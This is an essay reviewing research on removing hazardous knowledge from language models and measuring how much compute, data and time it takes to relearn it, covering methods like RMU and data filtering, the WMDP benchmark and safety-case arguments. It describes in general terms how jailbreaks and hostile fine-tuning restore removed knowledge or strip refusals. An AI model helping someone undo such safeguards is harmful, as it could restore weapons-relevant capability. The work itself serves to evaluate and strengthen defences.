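# Measuring knowledge removal by the cost and time needed to relearn it

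## Removing knowledge from a language model, and the safety claim built on it

Knowledge removal is the attempt to make a language model ignorant of a chosen subject while keeping it competent at everything else. The subject is usually one that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Developers can leave the material out of the training text, which is called data filtering, or alter a model that has already learned it, which is called unlearning. The subject to be removed is called the forget domain, and everything the model should keep is called the retain domain.

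A successful removal would give the developer an unusually simple argument for safety: the model cannot help with a weapon because it lacks the necessary knowledge. But a model can relearn what was removed, so the strength of the argument depends on how difficult relearning is.

### How a model comes to know something

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model predicts each successive token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce its errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.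 Nobody selects the individual facts the model learns, so a model trained on text that includes virology learns some virology.

Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to some purpose by training it further on a smaller, selected set of text. Both stages proceed in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and the algorithm adjusts the weights once. Researchers measure the computing used in a training run by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication.

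Changing a model that somebody else has built takes far less work than building one, and much of the difficulty with removal comes from this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. When they later fine-tuned those models, each step covered 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens. The longest fine-tuning runs used some 305 million tokens, and pretraining used roughly 1,800 times as many.

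Who can make such changes depends on who holds the weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The provider can screen inputs and outputs, and can correct or withdraw the model later. Some providers also let customers fine-tune the model through the interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. Bengio and colleagues point out that publishing weights is irreversible, because a website can take down its own copy but not the copies people have already made. Theft could also put copies of a hosted model's weights beyond its provider's control, though they knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

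### Refusing, unlearning and never learning

The most common safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, class this as suppression, meaning that the knowledge no longer shows in the model's answers but remains in its weights. A user can often still get at it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusals, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

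Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. Interest in it first came from privacy law, because a company that deletes a person's records may still have a model that memorised them. Safety work has a wider aim, which can be to remove knowledge of a whole field. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as starting from a sample of text that the developer supplies, such as a set of papers. The updated model should neither show nor retain any knowledge of the kind in the sample, and its unrelated abilities should stay as they were.

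One of the best-known methods is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it, at first under the name CUT. It works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of the model computes on the way from input to output. The developer keeps one frozen copy of the model, F, and trains a second copy, U, to make the following sum as small as possible:

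total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average of ‖U(x) − (F(x) + c·h)‖², over hazardous texts x

retain loss = average of ‖U(y) − F(y)‖², over ordinary texts y

U(x) and F(x) are the two copies' activations at one chosen layer. The retain loss is small when ordinary text (Wikipedia articles) produces the same activations as before. The forget loss is small when hazardous text produces activations that have moved away from the original ones in the direction h, by an amount that c sets. α sets the balance between the two losses. In the first version, h was the difference between the model's activations when prompted as a novice in a subject and when prompted as an expert. The later version, called RMU, instead steers the activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. Both versions alter weights in only three neighbouring layers.

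In the first published results, CUT lowered the open model Zephyr-7B's score on four-option questions about hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's average on MMLU, a general examination in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores in introductory virology and computer security fell more.

Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts on a larger model, Yi-34B. The search broke the ordinary version in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it had produced only gibberish from the unlearned version. The test used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and they had hosted models in mind, where the provider applies the unlearning last and the attacker has no access to the weights. However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites seven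 earlier studies for the conclusion that current unlearning methods fail after just a few steps of hostile fine-tuning.

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data before the model can learn it. O'Brien and colleagues checked every document in their training set against a list of terms typical of biothreat research. The strict version of their filter removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent those documents to a small classifier that judged their content, and running the classifier took less than 1% of the FLOPs used for training. Models trained on the remaining data did about as well on subjects outside biology as an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind the work, explains the appeal by example in its blog post *Deep Ignorance*: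 a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses. Rathi and Radford hide individual tokens rather than removing whole documents, since a harmless document can contain a few harmful lines.

Only whoever pretrains the model can filter its pretraining data. The filter also has to catch nearly everything that teaches the unwanted capability, as Siddiqui and colleagues stress. If the model learns the capability anyway, the developer must adjust the data and pay to train the model again.

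### Testing with stand-ins

Any of these methods needs a test, but a public exam on weapon-making would teach weapon-making. Li and colleagues therefore built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They sorted knowledge in these fields into three bands: what any student learns; expert material that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of dangerous knowledge; and working instructions for a weapon. The questions come from the middle band. At least two experts checked each one, and the team removed any that a specialist flagged as sensitive.

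The first release of WMDP had 4,157 questions. The current one has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), with about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). WMDP is still a standard test for unlearning. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), from September, uses it to test the same Zephyr-7B model, and uses MMLU to check whether the model keeps the knowledge it should. Zephyr-7B dates from 2023, so a good part of the evidence on unlearning comes from models much weaker than those people now use.

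Li and colleagues partly tested whether harmless questions can stand in for harmful ones. They privately gave the models 122 biology questions that they had set aside as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy was similar to that on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence about factual recall but weaker evidence about danger. A model that scores low probably lacks knowledge a weapon-maker would need, but one that scores high may still be unable to put the facts together.

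A model could also score well above chance on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so they added a stricter set of 868 questions that leaves out those three other models had answered correctly from the options alone.

Some researchers remove a harmless subject instead of a dangerous one. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to forget and biology as one of the subjects to keep. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so a filter aimed at those capabilities would have had no visible effect. Medicine has existing exams, including questions from the United States licensing exam, and is close enough to biology to show whether a filter removes too much. A harmless subject also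 lets a team publish more, and EleutherAI gave that reason for being fairly open about its biology data and results. Tests on a stand-in subject cannot establish whether the hazardous material would be as easy to remove or relearn.

Useful knowledge is close to dangerous knowledge, which limits how much anyone would want to remove. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly argues that removing all school chemistry so that a model could never produce something dangerous is likely too broad.

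### The claim that a system is unable

Developers may write a safety case to show that a system is safe to release. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Knowledge removal is especially relevant to one kind of safety case argument.

An inability claim is the claim that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes such a system as one that could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which the incapacity must hold in any realistic setting with every restriction lifted, and must persist as the system learns or as people modify it.

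Clymer and colleagues explain the alternatives with the analogy of a robber and a diamond. A robber who is an infant cannot steal the diamond, which illustrates inability. A robber in jail might be able to steal it but cannot get to it. This illustrates what they call a control argument, which rests on restraints around the system, such as monitoring, isolation and secure storage of the weights. An honest person, who leaves the diamond alone even when free to take it, illustrates a trustworthiness argument, which rests on evidence that the system behaves well.

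Under this scheme, refusal training is evidence about conduct, and a screen on a hosted model's output is a restraint. Unlearning and filtering aim at inability. These categories get mixed up in practice. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example argument that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and supports it with training that makes the system refuse. Refusals cannot support that claim, because people can remove them by modifying the system.

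Almost the only safety argument left for an open-weight model is that it is unable to cause harm. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer contain the model, and other people can train away its safe behavior.

A low score on WMDP reflects only what a model can answer without help, using its current weights. The model can later regain what it lacks. If the weights are public, someone can start retraining them the same day. A model can also learn without new weights. An agent, meaning a model that software allows to act over many steps and use tools, can search for missing information, keep notes, try something and look at the result. O'Brien and colleagues found that when their filtered models were given a passage containing the answer, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model on hazardous biology questions. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may also rebuild what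 it lost by recombining the harmless knowledge it kept.

Removal can still be useful. EleutherAI hoped its filter would hold against people with little data, and never expected it to withstand unlimited training on good data. Resistance to relearning is a matter of degree, and safeguards can differ widely. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards gave way within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, while their filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after about 10,000. Both kinds of safeguard might have passed the same test on the day of release. Telling them apart requires measuring how much computing, data, money and time it takes to undo the removal and, for an agent, how many attempts.

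## Defining the cost of relearning

Measuring a memory by the effort of relearning it is an idea much older than machine learning. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), considered a poem that someone learns by heart and half a year later can no longer recite. A recall test finds at best a few fragments. Yet the person needs noticeably less time to learn the poem again than it took at first, and Ebbinghaus used the difference to measure the memory that recall had missed. Psychologists call this measure savings:

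savings = (original effort − relearning effort) / original effort

Suppose a model takes 1,000 training steps to learn a subject, loses it, and then takes 200 steps to relearn it. The savings are (1,000 − 200) / 1,000, or 80%. Savings of 0% mean relearning took as many steps as the original learning, and savings of 100% mean no relearning was necessary.

Ebbinghaus tested himself on nonsense syllables. In a typical test, he learned eight lists of 13 syllables until he could recite each list twice without a mistake, then relearned them after a set interval. One group of lists took 1,069 seconds to learn and 813 seconds to relearn a month later, a difference of 256 seconds. He subtracted 85 seconds from the original time for the recitations, which memory could not shorten, and calculated savings of 256 / 984, or 26%. On average, savings fell from 58% after 19 minutes to 34% after a day and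 21% after 31 days. Results from one person are weak evidence, but Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, got similar results from another person, who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

The score can depend on how well the learner has to know the material before stopping. Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, show that it does not if memory strength grows at a constant rate. At a rate r, learning to some standard takes a time L and builds up a strength of rL. If a fraction f of that strength survives, the learner has to rebuild rL(1 − f), which takes a time of L(1 − f). The savings are then exactly f, whatever the standard was. The proof fails if the rate changes during learning, as it usually does in neural networks.

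### Relearn time and the anamnesis index

Privacy researchers needed a similar test once they began deleting people's data from image classifiers. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) used relearn time as one of six checks on whether a network had forgotten the deleted images. They trained the network on those images again and counted the epochs (full passes through the images) until its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fell to a fixed threshold.

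Measuring relearning time revealed failures that ordinary scores had missed. In one experiment, a classifier of ten celebrities' faces had to forget one of them. A simple method is to train the network to increase its errors on that person's photographs. Afterwards it misclassified all of those photographs and none of the other training photographs, as would a network that had never seen the person. But networks treated this way relearned very quickly, which suggests that little information had left the weights. Golatkar and colleagues proposed adding noise to the weights instead. Their networks relearned more slowly, at a pace closer to that of a network that had never seen the person, but they also misclassified about 3% of the faces they were meant to remember.

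A raw count of epochs or steps is hard to compare across models and datasets. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, therefore divided it by the count for a model that had never seen the data, and called the result the anamnesis index:

anamnesis index = relearning steps for the unlearned model / relearning steps for a model trained from scratch without the forgotten data

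Both counts stop when the model comes within a margin of α% of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten classes, with 5% to 10% suggested. The margin was added because some unlearned models regained much of their accuracy in very few steps and then took a long time to regain the rest. A margin that is too wide pushes every index towards 1, and one that is too narrow makes the results unstable.

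On a standard set of small photographs, Chundawat and colleagues measured an index of 0.11 for one classifier after a noise-based baseline method. Their preferred method, which trains a fresh network on the old one's outputs and filters out the unwanted class, gave 0.81. With two other networks the index reached 143, 211 and 212, which they call anomalous and attribute to the reference model relearning within a single epoch. In a test on handwritten digits, the noise-based method left a network that still recognised 99.4% of the zeros it was supposed to forget, compared with 99.6% before, yet the index was a perfect 1. The most likely explanation is that both models met the target at the first check. An index like this needs a reference model that takes many counting units to relearn, and it should be reported with the unlearned model's score before relearning.

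### A general definition

The relearning cost of a model is the least resource that brings it back to a stated level of the removed capability. In symbols:

C(M) = the minimum of cost(p), over all procedures p in P for which score(p(M)) ≥ τ

M is the model, P is the class of procedures someone might use on it, p(M) is the model after procedure p, and τ is the recovery threshold. The definition takes a minimum because anyone who wants the knowledge back will look for the procedure with the lowest cost. Experimenters can only try some of the procedures in P, so a measured cost may be higher than the true minimum.

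The class P needs limits. Golatkar and colleagues point out that their theory guards against an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and could, for example, simulate every possible training run. They suggest studying realistic attackers instead. Without limits, P would include training a new model from scratch on unfiltered data. That works whatever the developer removed, so no relearning cost could exceed the cost of training from scratch.

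To define a relearning cost, researchers have to specify the capability, the threshold, the procedures, the data and the resource. The capability is only what the test measures. With WMDP, for example, the figure is the cost of regaining the ability to answer four-option questions, which might be lower than the cost of regaining practical competence. The threshold can be a fixed level, as with relearn time, or depend on the original model's score, as in the anamnesis index.

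A description of the procedure should state which weights the training may change, how many settings the experimenters may try, and whether failed attempts count towards the cost. It should also state whether the model has to keep its other abilities, since a model that relearns virology but can no longer write coherently is of little use. Finally, it should state whether the training data is the original text, new text on the same subject, or only loosely related material.

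The resource could be steps, tokens, FLOPs, hours or money, and there is no fixed conversion between them. For example, 200 fine-tuning steps with 16 passages per step, the batch size O'Brien and colleagues used, come to about 6.6 million tokens, while 200 steps with one passage each would cover only 0.4 million. Two runs that see the data in a different order may also reach the threshold at different times, so a single run is weak evidence of a model's relearning cost.

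### Comparing with a model that never learned

The anamnesis index generalises in the same way:

R = C(unlearned model) / C(never-trained reference)

The capability, threshold, class of procedures, data and resource have to be the same for both models. Each model should be trained with the procedure in the class that works best for it, because a learning rate that favours one model would distort the ratio.

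The earlier example shows what the ratio adds to the savings score. The model took 1,000 steps to learn a subject and 200 to relearn it, so its savings were 80%. That sounds like a failed removal, but it depends on the reference:

- If a never-trained reference needs 800 steps, R is 200 / 800 = 0.25. The unlearned model has a large head start, so traces of the subject remain.
- If the reference also needs 200 steps, R is 1, and the removal was as deep as never having learned. The reference knows everything except this subject, and that general knowledge alone accounts for the savings.
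- If the reference needs only 100 steps, R is 2. The unlearned model is worse at learning the subject than a model that has never met it, so something is obstructing its training.

Ebbinghaus made both comparisons. He observed that a forgotten poem takes less time to relearn than it originally took to learn, and less than a similar new poem would take now. For a person learning syllables, the two comparisons give much the same answer, since a new list takes about as long as the old one once did. When the original cost equals the reference cost, savings are 1 − R. For a language model, these costs are very different. The model learns virology during pretraining along with everything else, and nobody can say how much of the training cost was for virology. Even if someone could, a fully pretrained model that had missed the subject would probably learn it at a much lower cost, because it would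 already have general language ability.

The ratio doesn't show how large the costs are. A perfectly filtered model is its own never-trained reference, so its ratio is 1 by construction. If the reference can learn the subject in an afternoon for $50, so can the filtered model. Supporting an inability claim therefore requires the cost itself as well as the ratio.

### Whether ignorance is a ceiling

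If the aim is to remove information from a model, the best possible result is a model that never had it, so raising R above 1 brings no benefit. Chundawat and colleagues treat a value much higher than 1 as a fault. It may mean that the method changed the weights so much that an outsider could tell information had been deleted.

Slower relearning seems desirable if the aim is to stop people from using the knowledge, and Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, try to make relearning as slow as possible. But relearning may also be slow because the method has damaged the model, which now learns everything slowly. The three classifiers with ratios above 140 had all lost a lot of accuracy on the classes they were meant to keep, with one falling from 85% to 57%. A sensible control would be to teach both models an unrelated new subject. If the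 unlearned model also takes twice as long to learn that subject, a ratio of 2 suggests general damage.

Even if the obstruction is specific to the forget domain, it is a different kind of barrier from ignorance. A relearner has to get missing information from somewhere, whichever training method they use, but an obstacle to training may hold only for some methods. People can also switch models. If another open-weight model of similar ability never learned the subject and trains normally, anyone willing to use it avoids the extra cost. A ratio above 1 is therefore possible, but I expect it to be worth much less than it appears wherever such alternatives exist.

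### Recovery curves that cross

A relearning cost describes one point on a curve, where the model's score reaches the threshold. In the invented example below, two unlearned models and a never-trained reference learn a subject on which the original model scored 70%. All three start at 25%, the score expected from guessing.

| Fine-tuning steps | Model A | Model B | Never-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
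| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 50% | 30% | 38% |
| 200 | 58% | 40% | 50% |
| 300 | 62% | 55% | 58% |
| 400 | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| 500 | 68% | 70% | 70% |
| 600 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

With a recovery threshold of 50%, Model A relearns in 100 steps, Model B in 300 and the reference in 200. The ratios to the reference are 0.5 and 1.5, so Model A seems to have kept traces of the subject and Model B seems to resist relearning. With a threshold of 70%, Model A takes 600 steps, Model B 400 and the reference 500. The ratios are then 1.2 and 0.8, so Model B seems to have kept traces and Model A seems to resist relearning.

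Model A's curve starts fast and finishes slowly, the shape that led Chundawat and colleagues to add their margin. For a dangerous subject, the right threshold would be the score at which a model starts to really help someone, but nobody knows what that score is on a test like WMDP. Publishing the whole curve, or at least the costs at several thresholds, would be safer.

Tran and Woo avoid choosing a threshold by adding up the whole curve. Their measure, relearning convergence delay, is in practice a sum over a fixed number of steps K:

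delay = the sum, for t = 0 to K, of (error after t steps − lowest error that training can reach)

Error here means the model's error on the forgotten data, so the delay is the area between the recovery curve and its final level. In the example, the total shortfall from 70% across all scores is 92 points for Model A, 130 for Model B and 115 for the reference. By this measure Model B is the hardest to restore, even though it is the first to recover completely. Using this total still involves a judgement about which part of the curve matters, because a slow start adds more to it than a slow finish.

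Tran and Woo also offer a theory of what makes the delay long. Picture the loss as a landscape in which height is the model's error and training walks downhill. If the landscape is convex, which roughly means a single bowl, and training uses plain gradient descent with a suitable step size, they show that

0 ≤ delay ≤ (λ₁ / λ_d) × (current loss − lowest possible loss)

Here λ₁ is the curvature of the landscape in its most sharply curved direction, and λ_d is the curvature in its flattest. Their ratio, the condition number, is high when the landscape is a long, narrow valley, where gradient descent is slow. According to the formula, relearning should take longer if the model starts higher up the slope or the valley is narrower. The paper's method is designed to do both by training the model to make more errors on the forgotten data and repeatedly mixing random noise into the weights.

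The theory assumes that training ends at the same best weights wherever it starts, and that the condition number keeps falling along the way. The more general version also assumes strong convexity, which means even the flattest direction curves upwards by some minimum amount, and smoothness, which limits how sharply the slope can change. These assumptions rule out flat stretches, multiple valleys and sudden cliffs, but real networks do not satisfy them. Chundawat and colleagues call the loss landscape of image networks "vastly non-convex", and Golatkar and colleagues note that in general nobody can guarantee upward curvature in every direction. If the flattest direction has no curvature, λ_d is zero and the upper limit is infinite.

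Even if the assumptions held, the inequality would be of limited use to a developer. It gives an upper bound on relearning time, but a safety argument requires a lower bound, and the only one in the formula is zero.

The experiments gave mixed results. On image classifiers, Tran and Woo's method generally produced long delays, and the ranking of methods stayed much the same across three step sizes. They also tried to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Plain gradient descent cannot train that model, so they measured relearning with Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Adding their two techniques to an existing unlearning method called SalUn halved its nudity score, from 0.50 to 0.25, but the delay also fell, from 530 to 507. With a second method, ESD, the score fell too, and the delay dropped from 538 to 517. This faster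 relearning is the opposite of what the theory was meant to achieve. They attribute it to Adam, which anyone relearning the material would be free to use. The delay is still reasonable to measure, but a long delay under one training algorithm is poor evidence of a long delay under another.

### What the word "unlearning" promises

The ratio R uses a model never trained on the data as its standard. Researchers disagree about what unlearning is for, and so about whether this standard is the right one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified set of data. Under their definition, unlearning a subset F of the training set D succeeds when the resulting model is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained on D without F.

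Most safety work instead aims to make the model lose a capability. Yoon, Jun and No argue that someone has to decide where such a capability begins and ends. Forgetting how to help with bombs could mean losing only step-by-step instructions or losing a good deal of chemistry, and a list of training documents can't be used to determine which. They class WMDP as a test of capability suppression, meaning that it checks whether scores in hazardous subjects have fallen. They do not claim that the knowledge is always still in the weights.

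Unlearning can succeed at matching a retrained model and still fail to remove the knowledge. If one virology textbook were deleted from a training set that contained fifty others, a model retrained on the rest would still know virology, and so would an unlearned model that matched it. Golatkar and colleagues saw something similar when they removed 100 photographs of one celebrity and left the others in. A network retrained without the 100 photographs still identified about 85% of them correctly. In such a case the retrained reference model may already be above the recovery threshold, which makes its relearning cost zero and the ratio meaningless. A safety test therefore needs a reference model trained without any data from the forget domain.

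The meaning of a high ratio also depends on the goal. If the goal is to match a retrained model, ratios of 2 and 0.5 are both failures, because either one means the model differs from the retrained one. If the goal is to keep a capability out of reach, 2 is better than 1, at least until someone gets around the obstruction.

Yoon, Jun and No consider several objections. One is that many products only need the model not to answer. They agree where the only goal is to control outputs, but point out that a model can stop answering questions from a dataset while keeping a wider skill that the dataset taught it. In their example, a model trained without permission on another model's mathematical reasoning might fail every problem in that dataset and still be better at mathematics because of the training. Another objection is that a retrained model may be the wrong target, since it might make up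 answers to questions it can no longer answer properly. They reply that unlearning is meant only to remove the influence of the data, and that getting the model to abstain is a different goal.

The most practical objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a leading language model just as a reference. Yoon, Jun and No accept substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the model was trained on the data, as long as researchers explain what the substitute can and cannot show. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each use came with a qualifier and a matching test.

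I agree that the two goals need different tests, but the word "unlearning" can probably no longer be limited to one of them. *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) uses it for both. The paper compares classifiers with a model retrained without the deleted data. It also suppresses nudity in an image generator and compares the resulting pictures with those from the original generator and two other methods.

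Comparing the unlearned model with a reference is useful under either meaning. Yoon, Jun and No recommend trying to restore the removed material through harmless fine-tuning, then comparing the result with that of the same fine-tuning on a retrained model. If only the unlearned model recovers the material, it still retained the data's influence before fine-tuning. Without the reference, a fast recovery could equally be due to the model learning quickly in general.

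## Telling hidden knowledge from absent knowledge

When a few minutes of fine-tuning on virology texts restore an unlearned model's score on virology questions, the weights may have retained the knowledge, as the reasoning behind Ebbinghaus's savings score would suggest, or the model may have quickly learned it from the texts.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with relearning time. They instead split the removed facts at random into two groups, retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. This requires no comparison with a model that was never trained on the facts. If nothing in the first group implies anything in the second, the retraining cannot have taught the model the second group's answers, so any it recovers must have been in the weights.

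### Memories that return without rehearsal

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found that when a small neural network relearns some facts, it can also recover unrelated ones. They taught the network 100 pairs, each matching one random ten-bit string to another. Once it knew them all, they taught it five new pairs without rehearsing the original 100, which damaged its memory of them. When they then retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, its performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as much as on the retrained ones. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten pairs and tested the other 90.

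The pairs were random, so the network could not have worked out the other 90 from the ten. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that a network stores each pair across many connections, and each connection helps store many pairs. Retraining on a few pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values, which were right for the other pairs too.

They illustrate this with a network with only two weights, so every possible setting is a point on a plane. The settings that give the right answer for one pair form a straight line, and those for a second pair form another. The trained network sits where the lines cross. A random disturbance moves it to some point on a circle around the crossing, and retraining on the first pair moves it directly towards the first line. From more than half of the circle, that step also brings it closer to the second line. The effect disappears if the lines cross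 at right angles.

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved a stronger version for linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose random noise disturbs all n weights of such a network, which then fully relearns n₂ of its old associations. With random inputs, the expected share of the error that disappears on the other associations is

n₂ / n

If the network has 100 weights, relearning 90 of 100 associations reduces its error on the other ten by an average of 90%. If it has 1,000 weights, the average reduction is only 9%.

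Stone and Jupp distinguish this effect, in which relearning some forgotten items restores others, from ordinary generalisation. A network that learns enough points on a smooth curve will do well on the other points because the learned points are informative about them. The effect Stone and Jupp describe doesn't require the items to be related in this way. They write that if the same neurons stored French and unicycling, someone who had forgotten both might improve their French by relearning to unicycle. People who learned the letter positions on an unusual keyboard, forgot them and then relearned some also recovered others, although not every study of human memory has found the effect.

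The formula also suggests that the effect should be tiny in a language model, which has billions of weights. If unlearning worked like random noise, retraining on a few hundred facts would restore almost no others. But a method like RMU trains the model to treat everything in the forget domain in much the same way, and reversing that treatment for some facts may reverse it for the rest. A large recovery of facts left out of the retraining would suggest that the method had blocked many facts in the same way.

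### Testing language models on held-out facts

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to some question, θ the weights of the trained model and U the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

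Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so the researchers estimated it with the held-out test, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. Three of their four datasets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions regrouped into broad categories that share little information, and a version of WMDP without the questions that tested skills or overlapped with others. The fourth covered the randomly assigned birth years of invented people, which they first taught the model. In each test, they retrained the model on 628 questions and held back 157.

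They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training the model to make more errors on the forgotten facts (gradient difference), and training it on wrong answers. They measured success as

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts / original model's accuracy on held-out facts

with both models retrained on the same questions first, so that practice with the question format could not explain a recovery. On the pretrained facts, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%, in versions that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy elsewhere. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the historical dates, they pushed RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, and retraining still brought most of the held-out dates back.

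The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge retraining recovers, because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62% after retraining. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the rate to 81%. Deeb and Roger also reported the best result from several settings and stopping points, chosen using the held-out questions themselves, which would raise the scores a little. Neither problem is nearly large enough to overturn the result.

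A more serious concern is that the two groups of facts may not have been independent. Deeb and Roger checked this directly only for the invented birthdays. A model that had never learned any of them reached at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining on the others, so the retraining taught it very little about the held-out birthdays. For the historical dates and WMDP, they relied on how they built the datasets to keep the groups independent. Still, 628 questions seem unlikely to teach a model most of the answers to 157 others when the two sets overlap so little.

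They also tested whether the method finds knowledge that is certainly there. They taught a model invented birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them while training only the second half. Unlearning didn't change the first half, so the birthdays had to still be in it. Retraining the unlearned model on some of the birthdays raised its accuracy on the others from 35% to 83%.

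The invented birthdays gave a different result under ordinary unlearning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, and guessing alone would give at least 25%. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially than facts from pretraining and are easier to erase. If so, studies that teach a model made-up facts and then remove them will overstate how well unlearning works.

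A failed recovery is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If a method hid every fact separately, retraining on some would not uncover the others, and the test would wrongly suggest that they were gone. The test also works only for facts that can be learned independently. Deeb and Roger point out that it cannot cover a skill such as programming, because learning one half helps with the other. Much of what would make a model dangerous may be skills of this kind.

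### Checking against a model that really never learned

Small image classifiers take little compute to retrain from scratch, so one experiment can include both a held-out test and a reference model that never trained on the removed data. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025, revised January 2026), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues removed 500 photographs from classifiers trained on 50,000. They chose unusual pictures of aeroplanes because a classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that picture, so typical pictures cannot show whether unlearning worked.

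A classifier retrained without the 500 photographs identified about half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods lowered the original classifier's accuracy on them to about the same level, which would count as success by the usual standard. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the classifiers on the training photographs other than those 500. The retrained classifier's accuracy on the 500 stayed at about 50%, while that of some unlearned classifiers rose to nearly 100%, including those treated with a method closely related to RMU.

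This is clear evidence of hidden knowledge, because the fine-tuning taught the retrained classifier nothing about the forgotten pictures and so could not have taught the others. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the fine-tuning used new photographs instead of the old training set. Hinton and Plaut's account would predict this, since the old weights suited the old photographs best.

Siddiqui and colleagues also looked for properties of the weights that would predict recovery. The simplest was distance from the original weights, since the methods that barely moved them were the easiest to reverse. The researchers also mixed the weights of the original and unlearned classifiers in varying proportions. When a method was easy to reverse, accuracy stayed high for every mixture. When they mixed the original classifier with the retrained one instead, accuracy collapsed at intermediate proportions.

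They then built methods that push the weights further away, one of which adds random noise and then retrains the classifier on the photographs it should keep. These methods resisted relearning much better but made the classifier less accurate on new pictures. Stone and Jupp's networks also forgot through random noise but then recovered, probably because they had less spare capacity. An image classifier has far more weights than training pictures, so it can relearn the retained pictures without returning to its old weights.

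A large change in a network's weights does not by itself prove that knowledge was removed. Shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, produces a network with very different weights that gives exactly the same answers.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Researchers can rarely compare an unlearned large language model with one retrained without the data, so some examine the model's internals instead. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if a brief relearning phase nearly restores the model's score on the forgotten data, and catastrophic if the model's other abilities also collapse. The goal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic, which they found exceptionally hard to achieve.

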